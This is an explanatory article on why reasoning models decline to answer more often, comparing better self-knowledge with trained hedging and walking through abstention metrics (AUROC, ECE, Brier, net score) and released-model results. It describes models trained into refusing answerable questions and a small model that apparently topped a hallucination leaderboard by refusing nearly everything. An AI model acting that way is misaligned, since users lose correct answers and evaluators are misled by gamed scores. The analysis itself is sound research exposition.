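# When reasoning models abstain more: better self-knowledge or learned hedging

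## The two explanations for a model that declines more often

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before its final answer. Some of these models decline to answer more often than earlier models, and there are two main explanations. Reasoning may help a model tell which of its answers are right, so that it holds back the wrong ones. Or training may have taught the model to be cautious whether or not it has the right answer. If the first explanation is correct, users can learn something about the question from a refusal, but if the model has only learned caution, they lose correct answers without any benefit.

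### Reasoning models and thinking budgets

An ordinary chat model starts answering immediately. Before its final answer, a reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, which the user may see in full, in summary or not at all. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training as two phases. Developers first fine-tune a model on long worked solutions, often written by a stronger reasoning model. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. Neither phase has to include examples of declining to answer.

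The thinking budget is the number of tokens a model may spend on its reasoning trace before it must answer. Researchers often enforce it. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) cut reasoning short by inserting the marker that ends the thinking stage, so the model had to give its best answer so far. To prolong reasoning, they suppressed that marker and appended the word "Wait". In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop, then rereads the word after the "Wait" and finds three. The extra thinking raised their model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of thirty.

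Commercial models offer looser control over reasoning length. OpenAI's developer guide lists effort settings from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts all of them, and gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens for a trace. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, describes effort as soft guidance. The user caps the total output but sets no token budget for thinking, and the model may skip thinking on a simple question. Comparing "low" with "high" effort therefore does not fix how much reasoning each question receives.

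### Ways of declining

Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Know Your Limits*, define abstention as the refusal to answer a query and treat it as a spectrum. A model may say plainly that it does not know. It may answer with a caveat, or offer conflicting conclusions. It may also give an answer and state a low confidence in it, say 30%, which leaves the decision to the user. And sometimes the model declines nothing, but a rule outside it compares a confidence score with a threshold and withholds the answers that fall below. These forms differ as evidence. An outside rule has no manner to learn, so its results reflect only the confidence score and the chosen threshold. Caveats are a matter of wording, and training can change wording while leaving everything else alone. (The survey also counts refusals of harmful requests as abstention. They raise different issues, and the two explanations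 do not concern them.)

A model may decline because it lacks the answer, or because the question as worded has no single answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) includes a question of the first kind: "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" The answer is Idaho, and anyone with the right article can find it, but a model may not have retained it. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?", from *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026), is of the second kind. Nobody can answer it as it stands, because more than one film has that title, but adding "2006" before "film" makes it answerable.

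A model needs information about its own memory to decline the rodeo question for good reason, but it needs only to read carefully to decline the *Casino Royale* question. It could improve at one without improving at the other. The two kinds of abstention are not completely separate, though. Itai and colleagues class a question about the author of an invented novel as a limit of the model's knowledge, though no human could name the author either. They also found that when they added, during processing, the pattern of internal activity that goes with one kind of abstention, the other kind changed too. Pushing a model to decline in one setting may therefore also affect how often it declines in the other.

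Research on the subject is older than reasoning models. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model could predict which questions it would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each of a large set of trivia questions, graded them, and trained the model to estimate from the question alone the probability that it knew the answer. On new trivia questions, their largest model scored a question it could answer above one it could not about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a sentence-completion task outside its training, the figure was only 61%. For one question about a rodeo hall of fame, the estimate rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put an encyclopedia article about the Idaho hall in front of the question. Because they had trained the model for this task, the result is evidence of what a model can learn to predict, but much weaker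 evidence of what a released chatbot does unprompted.

### Better information, more caution, or some of each

The self-knowledge explanation is that reasoning gives the model evidence it did not have when it first read the question. A trace may contain the same calculation done twice with different results, or four candidate answers and no reason to prefer any of them, and the model can use that text when it decides whether to answer. Kadavath and colleagues had already seen a small version of this when their models judged one of their own answers more accurately if the prompt also showed several others they had produced. Zeng and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter chat model with a version fine-tuned on reasoning traces. On competition mathematics, the chance that a right answer carried higher stated confidence than a wrong one rose from about 70% to 81%. Accuracy also rose from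 10% to 66%, so the two percentages come from different mixes of right and wrong answers. The change is still in the direction this explanation predicts. On this account, the model declines more because it catches errors it used to miss, and its standard for answering may not have changed.

If the learned-hedging explanation is right, a model may decline more often without any change in the information it has. Developers shape a model's manner with examples and ratings, which can favour careful wording. Wen and colleagues describe work in which researchers replaced a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and fine-tuned the model on the result. They also cite studies in which such fine-tuning made models more conservative, so that they refused more questions that deserved an answer. A model could learn from data like this that certain kinds of question call for a refusal,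 or simply that refusing is safe. The increase in refusals would then come from the training data, and reasoning would just have been added in the same generation of models. The reasoning trace might even include phrases of doubt that imitate the training examples.

Training can also push toward answering. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning discourages abstaining when it rewards only correct results. Several studies find that reasoning makes models abstain less. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), turning thinking on cut correct abstention by 14 percentage points when the models had no documents to consult.

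Many real models probably fall between the two explanations. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study perception, separates an observer's sensitivity (how well the evidence distinguishes one kind of case from another) from the criterion (how much evidence the observer requires before responding). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to models deciding whether to act. On a test of when to call a software tool, two small models had almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool and the other called it on most examples.

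Dong and colleagues then showed that training can move the criterion alone. They altered the internal activity of four models to make them readier to act, and trained an unaltered copy of each to imitate the altered one. The copies became readier to act, and none showed a significant change in sensitivity. When the researchers instead trained the models on correct answers, both sensitivity and the criterion changed, so ordinary training may well affect both. The experiments do not show that any developer has made a reasoning model overcautious, because they concern action and the copies became more ready to act, not less.

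In the mixed case, the model could always tell its shaky answers from its solid ones to some degree, but it now declines at a level of doubt it used to tolerate. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and begins to decline 20 of them. If the refusals are unrelated to correctness, they remove about 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and accuracy on the remainder stays at about 60%. If they remove 4 right answers and 16 wrong ones, accuracy on the remainder rises to 70%. The older model might have declined the same 20 questions if someone had asked it to be stricter, so the rise doesn't by itself show new self-knowledge.

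The threshold depends on the prompt as well as the model. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether an AI had written a text. Raising the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80% shifted the threshold in 48 of 72 comparisons and changed sensitivity only slightly. Two models given different instructions may abstain at different rates for that reason alone.

### Three claims within "self-knowledge"

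"The model knows what it knows" can mean at least three things, and evidence for the weakest does not establish the others.

The weakest claim is that the model carries a signal that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The signal may lie in the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, in the confidence it states, or in its hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers read hidden states with a probe, a small classifier trained to pick out one property. A signal is useful even if the model does not act on it. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) found that models with a more informative signal gained more accuracy when they answered only the half of the questions they were most confident about.

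A stronger claim is that the model uses this signal when it abstains. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this claim on four models in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. The models answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. In an analysis that also controlled for difficulty, confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, with roughly ten times the effect of alternatives such as the question's topic and form. Directly raising the internal confidence signal in one model reduced abstention, and lowering it increased abstention. The researchers describe a two-stage process in which the model forms a confidence estimate and then compares it with a threshold.

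The models had to reply with a single number, without a long reasoning trace, so the experiment does not show that reasoning models work the same way. The confidence that models stated in words helped predict their abstentions, even though it distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than their token probabilities did. Refusals may therefore depend partly on something other than the chance of error.

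The strongest claim for self-knowledge is that a model's confidence reflects what that model knows, not merely how hard the question looks. A model that doubts every obscure question will often be right, but so would an outsider who had never seen the model. Kadavath and colleagues raised this concern about their own result and compared two models with different training data on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model gave a higher estimate of its chance of knowing the answer for the questions it got right than for those only the other got right, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

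Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's. Over all questions, the other model's states generally worked about as well. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own states had a small advantage for facts, around 5%, and none for mathematics. The probes read the hidden states at the end of the question, before any reasoning, so the results don't show what a model might learn about its answer while working it out. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) provides another reason to doubt models' self-knowledge. An outside model given a record of a model's past behaviour predicted its future behaviour better than the model itself did. That study concerns behaviour in general, not the correctness of answers.

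The self-knowledge explanation can hold even if the model isn't introspecting. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) requires a genuinely introspective report to be accurate and to depend on the internal state it describes by a route that does not pass through text the model has already written. A reasoning model that declines because it rereads its trace and finds two conflicting results does not meet the second condition, since any reader of the trace could draw the same conclusion, but its refusal is still based on better information about its answer.

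### What each explanation predicts

The evidence on reasoning models comes in six main kinds, and the explanations in their pure forms lead one to expect different results from each.

| Kind of evidence | If reasoning improves self-knowledge | If training taught hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention rates of released models | New refusals fall mostly on questions the model would have got wrong | New refusals fall on right and wrong answers alike, and accuracy on the rest barely moves |
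| Experiments on the amount of thinking | With more thinking, confidence separates right from wrong better, and refusals follow it | Refusals stay level as thinking grows, or rise on right and wrong answers together |
| Unanswerable questions | The model declines the flawed question and answers its sound twin | The model declines both more often |
| Probes of hidden states | A probe reads correctness better after reasoning than before | A probe does no better, although the model declines more |
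| Analyses of written reasoning | Doubt in the trace is more common before wrong answers | Doubt is about as common before right answers |
| Training experiments | Training on reasoning alone improves the signal, with no reward for abstaining | Refusals rise only where examples or rewards favour them, and spread to questions the model can answer |

In the mixed case, refusals track correctness, but no better than the older model's confidence already did. Abstention rates alone cannot distinguish this from a real improvement in self-knowledge. Experiments like Kumaran and colleagues', which show that a model acts on its confidence, cannot either, because a model with a stricter threshold also acts on its confidence. To tell the two apart, researchers can measure how well the same model's confidence predicts correctness, either at several thinking budgets or before and after a known piece of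 training.

Scores on unanswerable questions need careful interpretation. A model that declines the ambiguous *Casino Royale* question and answers the version with the year has shown that it reads closely, but this is weak evidence that it can recognize when it has forgotten a fact, as in the Idaho example. A learned habit could also produce the same score if the flawed questions in the test resemble ones the model saw in training.

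## Measuring abstention: a stricter threshold or a better signal

To distinguish a better signal from a stricter threshold, researchers need to know which answers a model withheld and how many of them were right. Most of their measures come from research on image classifiers, weather forecasts and human perception. Several of these measures also change with the model's accuracy or threshold, so a better score does not always mean better self-knowledge.

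### Coverage and selective accuracy

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, split a system that can abstain into two parts. A classifier produces an answer to each question x. A selection function g(x) equals 1 if the system releases that answer and 0 if it replies "don't know". If a wrong answer counts as an error of 1 and a right answer as 0, the basic measures are:

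- coverage = average of g(x) over all questions
- selective risk = average of [error(x) × g(x)] ÷ coverage
- selective accuracy = 1 − selective risk

Selective risk is the share of released answers that are wrong. The selection function usually compares a confidence score with a threshold, and coverage falls as the threshold rises. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage at every threshold.

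The score only has to rank the answers, so it does not have to be a probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same image classifier. The first was the highest probability the network gave to any label, and the second measured how much its output varied when they switched off random parts of the network. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate at 60% coverage was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second. Because the classifier and the coverage were the same, the whole difference came from the score.

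### A worked example

Suppose three models each answer the same 100 questions and get 60 right. Each labels 50 of its answers high confidence, 30 medium and 20 low. Model C assigns these labels at random.

| Confidence | Answers | Right, Model A | Right, Model B | Right, Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 40 | 45 | 30 |
| Medium | 30 | 15 | 12 | 18 |
| Low | 20 | 5 | 3 | 12 |

If Model A answers everything, its accuracy is 60%. If it declines the low group, it gets 55 of the remaining 80 right, or 69%. If it declines the medium group as well, it gets 40 of 50 right, or 80%. A user would see a more careful and more reliable model, but it has only raised its threshold for answering and is no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

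AUROC does not change when the model becomes stricter, because it is calculated from all 100 answers, including those the model would withhold. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) defines AUROC as the share of such pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with half credit for ties. For Model A, the right answer has higher confidence in 1,425 pairs and the same confidence in 700, so AUROC is (1,425 + 350) ÷ 2,400, or 0.74.

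Model B has the same accuracy but better labels. At half coverage it gets 45 of 50 right, or 90%, and its AUROC is 0.84. Only the change from A to B improves self-knowledge. Model C, the pure case of hedging, stays at 60% accuracy however many questions it declines, and its AUROC is 0.5.

Researchers can make this comparison only if they see the withheld answers. If a model replies only "I don't know", nobody can tell whether it would have been right. One solution is to ask every question twice, as Kumaran and colleagues did. Another is to require a best guess and a confidence level every time and apply the threshold afterwards.

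AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers released against the share of wrong answers released, with one point for each threshold. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that when two models have equal accuracy, one has the better ROC curve throughout if and only if it has the better risk-coverage curve throughout. Either curve therefore leads to the same conclusion about Models A and B. The theorem does not cover models that differ in accuracy, as a reasoning model and an older one usually do.

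### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory describes the same distinction with two numbers. Let H be the share of right answers that a model releases and F the share of wrong answers that it releases. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

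A higher criterion means a stricter model. When Model A declines only the low group, H is 0.92 and F is 0.63, which gives a sensitivity of 1.06 and a criterion of −0.85. When it also declines the medium group, the criterion rises to 0.12, but the sensitivity hardly changes, at 1.11.

For Model B, d′ is 1.46 at the looser threshold and 1.82 at the stricter one, although its labels are the same at both. The formula assumes that confidence varies equally among right and wrong answers, which isn't true of Model B or of real models. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* estimated the ratio of the spread for wrong answers to the spread for right answers at between 0.78 and 1.18 for four models. AUROC doesn't require this assumption. The formulas also fail if a model answers everything, because z(1) is infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which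 concerns refusals of harmful requests, uses the standard correction of adding 0.5 to the count of refusals and 1 to the total before calculating each rate.

A warning about risk can move the criterion, just as a stated share of AI texts can. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave three models tasks with two possible answers and told them that a mistake in one direction carried a high risk. On all three tasks, GPT-5's criterion was below −0.6 when one answer was the risky one and above 0.6 when the other was. Most comparisons across the three models showed no clear change in sensitivity, but in three of GPT-5's comparisons it differed by 18% to 41%, so the separation between criterion and sensitivity was not perfect.

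The same prompt can also affect two models differently, so using identical instructions does not guarantee that models will be equally strict. *Represented but misread* measured how far a change in the stated share of AI texts moved the models' log-odds, the logarithm of the odds they gave to "written by an AI". With one wording, the shift was 0.16 in the base version of Gemma 3 4B and 5.61 in the version with further training. For OLMo 3, it was 1.07 in the base model and 1.48 in the reasoning version. Part of the contrast is a matter of scale, because log-odds varied more in general after further training.

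Developers can change the criterion between releases, intentionally or not. Dong and colleagues measured readiness to act in 44 open models and found that, of two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the earlier was reluctant to act and the later was eager. They also found that a criterion can reflect a preference for particular words. When they reworded the question so that "No" meant "act", four of the 16 models they tested were close to neutral about acting but strongly preferred to answer "No". A preference for the phrase "I don't know" would similarly raise a model's refusal rate, and a researcher could not distinguish that preference from doubt using the refusal rate alone.

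### The best threshold depends on the penalty

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average. This is positive when

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

so a model that wants the highest score should answer above that level of confidence and abstain below it. With no penalty it should always answer. With c = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and with c = 20 it is about 0.95. (Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme use penalties of 0, 1 and 20 in *Is That Your Final Answer?* (2025).)

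*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) starts from the threshold instead. To make t the right confidence threshold for answering, a grader should deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for an error, which is 9 points for a threshold of 0.9 and 3 points for 0.75. (The paper prints 2 for 0.75, which does not fit its formula.) It recommends stating the threshold in the instructions, since the model otherwise has no information about how heavily errors are penalized. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so the best threshold on those tests is zero.

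*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) attributes this rule to Chow, who published it in 1970. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining carries a smaller penalty d, the rule is to answer when the chance of being right exceeds 1 − d. In the points system above, abstaining loses 1 point relative to a correct answer and an error loses 1 + c, so d is 1 ÷ (1 + c) and the threshold is the same. To follow the rule, a model only has to determine whether its chance of being right is above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the model should answer whether that chance is 0.88 or 0.96.

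With a penalty of 1, Model A earns 30 points from its high group, nothing from its medium group and −10 from its low group, so its best score is 30. Model B's best score is 40, so the better signal adds 10 points. With a penalty of 20, answering the high group would leave Model A at −160 and Model B at −55, so both should decline all 100 questions. A model can have good self-knowledge and still refuse everything, and refusal rates are hard to compare unless the models faced the same penalty.

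To apply the rule itself, a model also needs confidence values that are accurate as probabilities. If Model A assigned its high-confidence answers a 97% probability of being right, it would answer them under the penalty of 20 and lose many points, even though its AUROC would still be 0.74.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' stated confidence agrees with their choice to abstain. They asked five small Qwen2.5 models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and separately to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one. Under that scoring, a model should answer whenever it is more than two-thirds sure, so a model that is 90% sure should never pass. The models gave ratings of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet passed in 27% of those cases. The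 ratings and the choices were almost uncorrelated (−0.07). At least one of the two was therefore a poor measure of how well these models could judge their own answers, and a study that used only one would have missed the disagreement.

### Why calibration error misleads

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how closely confidence agrees with accuracy. Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence and compare the accuracy of each bin with its average confidence:

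ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ N) × |accuracy of bin − average confidence of bin|

A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to withhold. Any threshold withholds either all of the answers or none, and AUROC is 0.5. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE for this reason.

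A low Brier score is harder to achieve than a low ECE. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. Suppose Model A states 80%, 50% and 25% for its three groups, Model B states 90%, 40% and 15%, and Model C always states 60%. All three have an ECE of zero, but their Brier scores are 0.19, 0.14 and 0.24.

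Weather forecasters have long split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is a squared version of calibration error, and here it is zero for all three models. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for each. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy. It is about 0.05 for Model A, 0.10 for Model B and zero for Model C, and it accounts for all of the difference between the models.

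Recalibrating scores after the fact cannot add resolution, which is how well the scores separate cases with different probabilities. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always 50% when half the cases have a 90% chance and the other half a 10% chance. The score is already perfectly calibrated, and recalibrating it cannot separate the two groups because every case has the same score.

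Ghosh and colleagues found the same conflict in real models. On 842 questions for which they had every signal, confidence stated in words was better calibrated than agreement among ten sampled answers, with an ECE of 0.033 against 0.068. But agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a lower Brier score. Stated confidence stayed close to the average accuracy, which kept its ECE low but made it a poor basis for abstaining.

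Training can produce the same kind of false progress in reasoning models. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the reasoning model Qwen3-8B with a reward for right answers and a penalty equal to the squared error in its stated confidence. ECE fell, which by itself would look like better self-knowledge, but AUROC did not improve. Before training, the model stated confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of its answers, and training mostly moved its confidence among a few high values.

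Confidence ratings often cluster on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that the three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of the ratings from each of six models on a scale of 0 to 100. This leaves most ECE bins nearly empty and makes the estimate unreliable. It also makes abstention coarse. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those, and no threshold on the rating can separate those right answers from the wrong ones.

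### Separating accuracy from discrimination

Reasoning often makes a model more accurate, and this complicates any before-and-after comparison. The gain from abstaining follows from the definitions. If a is accuracy on all questions, then

selective accuracy − a = a(1 − a) × (H − F) ÷ coverage

For Model A at half coverage, H is 0.67 and F is 0.25, so the formula gives a gain of 20 points. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) proves a theorem with the same structure for a method that samples several chains of reasoning. If confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones, no threshold produces a gain. Even with good separation, the gain shrinks when nearly all or nearly none of the answers are right.

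If training lifts accuracy from 60% to 90% and leaves H and F at Model A's values, abstaining raises accuracy from 90% to 96%, a gain of six points instead of twenty, though the signal is just as good. A model that gets 80% right overall and abstains at random has a selective accuracy of 80% at half coverage, the same as Model A, even though its abstentions don't track its errors. High selective accuracy is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge unless the study also reports accuracy with no abstention.

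Many studies summarise the risk-coverage curve by the area under it, or AURC, which averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that this area gives too much weight to confident errors. An error at the top of the ranking counts at every level of coverage, and it raises the risk most at the lowest levels, where few answers are released. Among 100 answers, it adds about seven times as much to the area as an error in the middle. In one comparison of image classifiers, AURC favoured the system with the lower accuracy and the worse ranking because of a handful of confident errors, many of them on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. A common variant subtracts the area that a perfect ranking would leave, but the result still depends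 on accuracy.

Traub and colleagues propose an area based on the share of all questions, declined ones included, on which the system releases a wrong answer. They call it AUGRC, and it has an exact relation to accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

The AUGRC is 0.14 for Model A, 0.12 for Model B and 0.20 for Model C. If Model A's accuracy rose to 80% and its AUROC stayed at 0.74, its AUGRC would fall to 0.06, a much larger improvement than the difference between A and B. The measure suits a buyer who wants few undetected errors, but a researcher testing whether a model has better self-knowledge should report accuracy and AUROC separately.

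AUROC can also rise when performance on the task improves but self-assessment does not, a problem psychologists have studied in people. A person who judges whether a faint image is present, and then rates their confidence in that judgment, uses the same evidence for both. A clearer image improves the judgment and also makes the ratings separate right from wrong better, even if the person is no better at self-assessment. Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′, the sensitivity an ideal observer would need on the original task to produce the observed confidence ratings. They divide it by d′, the person's sensitivity on the task itself. A ratio of 1 means the ratings use all the available evidence.

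Servajean and Servajean calculated the ratio for three models on three two-way tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence came from speech or writing. It ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the ratio did not differ significantly between tasks, but AUROC did, and it rose and fell with d′. In one comparison between two models on different tasks, one model had the higher ratio and the other had the higher AUROC. If reasoning makes a task easier, AUROC may therefore rise even if the model is no better at judging itself, though the user still gets a more useful signal.

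A high AUROC may also reflect only the difficulty of the questions. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates a confidence score that depends only on how hard each question is, not on the answer. The score has perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.83, about the same as Model B's. The change from Model A to Model B therefore supports only the weakest of the three claims about self-knowledge, that the model has a useful signal.

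### An information measure and a faulty scorer

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, by the independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli, applies these ideas to factual questions with free-form answers. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered 8,000 questions at seven temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words, for a total of 224,000 trials. The study measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. None of the four was a reasoning model, so the results can inform how to measure self-knowledge but don't show whether reasoning improves it.

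Cacioli first used the meta-d′ ratio and then abandoned it. The ratio requires a two-way choice with its own sensitivity, which a free-form question lacks. A researcher can treat "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives, but then d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 almost by construction. The remaining variation in Cacioli's data followed the difference in the spread of confidence between right and wrong answers (rank correlation 0.95) and revealed little about self-knowledge.

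The replacement comes from information theory:

normalised information = I(correctness; confidence) ÷ H(correctness)

Here H(correctness) is the entropy of correctness, which measures how uncertain an observer is about whether an answer is right before seeing the confidence. The numerator, the mutual information, is how much seeing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The ratio is 0 if the confidence gives no information about whether the answer is right and 1 if it removes all uncertainty. It is 0.15 for Model A, 0.33 for Model B and 0 for Model C. Changing the threshold doesn't affect the ratio, because the formula doesn't include a threshold.

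On trivia questions, the four models' information scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.30. Gemma 2 was the most accurate, at 63%, but had the least informative confidence, while the base version of Llama 3 had the most informative confidence despite being the least accurate, at 48%. Accuracy gains at half coverage followed the same order as the information scores, from 17 points for Gemma to 26 for Llama. AUROC also ranked the models in this order, so the new measure did not change the ranking in this sample.

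Earlier versions of the study had reported a more striking result, in which ranking the models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. This was largely due to the automatic scorer, which compared each answer with a list of accepted answers and often rejected a correct one inside a longer sentence. Checked against 1,200 human judgments, the scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. In a previous paper, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), Cacioli had noticed a miss rate of 30% and argued that it would not affect the relative order of the conditions. The scorer's errors did affect the comparison between models, because some models wrote longer answers than others.

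Cacioli then changed the scorer to accept a correct answer anywhere in the sentence. Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points, and its confidence went from the most informative of the four models to the third most. The inverse relation between accuracy and informativeness weakened to a rank correlation of −0.80 on the trivia questions, which is little evidence with only four models, and disappeared on the second set of questions. In a further check on seven models, about 18% of the answers the corrected scorer rejected were still right, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4. Reasoning models and chat models may differ in how they phrase their final answers, so a scorer with this flaw could make one group's confidence look more informative than the other's when it is not.

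## How often released reasoning models decline, and at what cost

OpenAI has published one of the clearest cases of a reasoning model that declines far more often than its predecessor. When it announced *Why Language Models Hallucinate* in September 2025, the company compared two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, almost never declined to answer, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined just over half the time.

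| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

OpenAI reports the first three columns, and selective accuracy follows from them (for the newer model, 22 ÷ 48 is 46%). Per hundred questions, the newer model answered about half as many as o4-mini, with 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. If it had matched o4-mini's accuracy and declined at random, about 12 of its 48 answers would have been right (24%), instead of 22.

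To produce these figures by declining at random, gpt-5-thinking-mini would have needed to get about 46% right when answering everything, nearly double o4-mini's score. A gap that large is unlikely between two small models from the same company, so gpt-5-thinking-mini was probably declining selectively.

Both models reason before they answer, so the comparison still can't show that reasoning caused the difference. Their training differs, but OpenAI's announcement does not describe how. It does cite the company's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which states that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a confident answer that may be wrong. Training toward that goal could have made the newer model stricter about when to answer. Because o4-mini answered 99% of the questions, its results don't show whether it could have identified its own wrong answers.

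### How AA-Omniscience scores a refusal

A test that counts only right answers would put o4-mini two points ahead, which is why OpenAI argues that such tests reward guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, introduced a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. Its 6,000 questions cover six domains, including law, health and software engineering. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, and the models being tested must answer from memory.

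A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and declining earns 0. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and the best strategy is to answer only when confidence is above 50%. The SimpleQA results above would give o4-mini a net score of −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4, both below the 0 that either model would get by declining every question.

Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate:

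hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined, so a model can lower it just by declining more often. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right and 60 wrong. Its hallucination rate is 100%, and its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) is −20. If it declines 30 of the questions at random, it will get about 28 right and 42 wrong. The hallucination rate falls to 42 ÷ 72, or 58%, and the net score rises to −14. But the model is still right on only 40% of the questions it answers, and its users get about 12 fewer right answers.

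Random refusals move a net score toward zero, so they raise a negative score and lower a positive one. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, and nearly all of them could have raised their scores by refusing at random. The leading models of late 2026 score above 40. Refusing at random would lower their scores, so for them the net score is a better guide than the hallucination rate.

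In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model running without reasoning, had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. It probably did so by refusing nearly every question, since other models with about a billion parameters got only 4% to 7% of the questions right in the March 2026 results.

### Successive releases

The share of questions a model answers wrongly is its hallucination rate times the share it did not get fully right. The questions it got neither fully right nor wrong are refusals and partly right answers, and selective accuracy in the following tables excludes both. All of the models here reason before answering.

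| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Selective accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (high) | 25% | 60% | 15% | 29% | −36 |
| GPT-5 mini (high) | 24% | 41% | 35% | 37% | −17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 56% | 40% | 4% | 58% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 71% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 61% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | 65% | 22% | 13% | 75% | 43 |
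| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 74% | 43 |

Developers use gpt-5-thinking-mini under the name GPT-5 mini, so the first two rows repeat OpenAI's comparison on different questions. The newer model again gave only slightly fewer right answers than the older one, though the difference in refusals was smaller.

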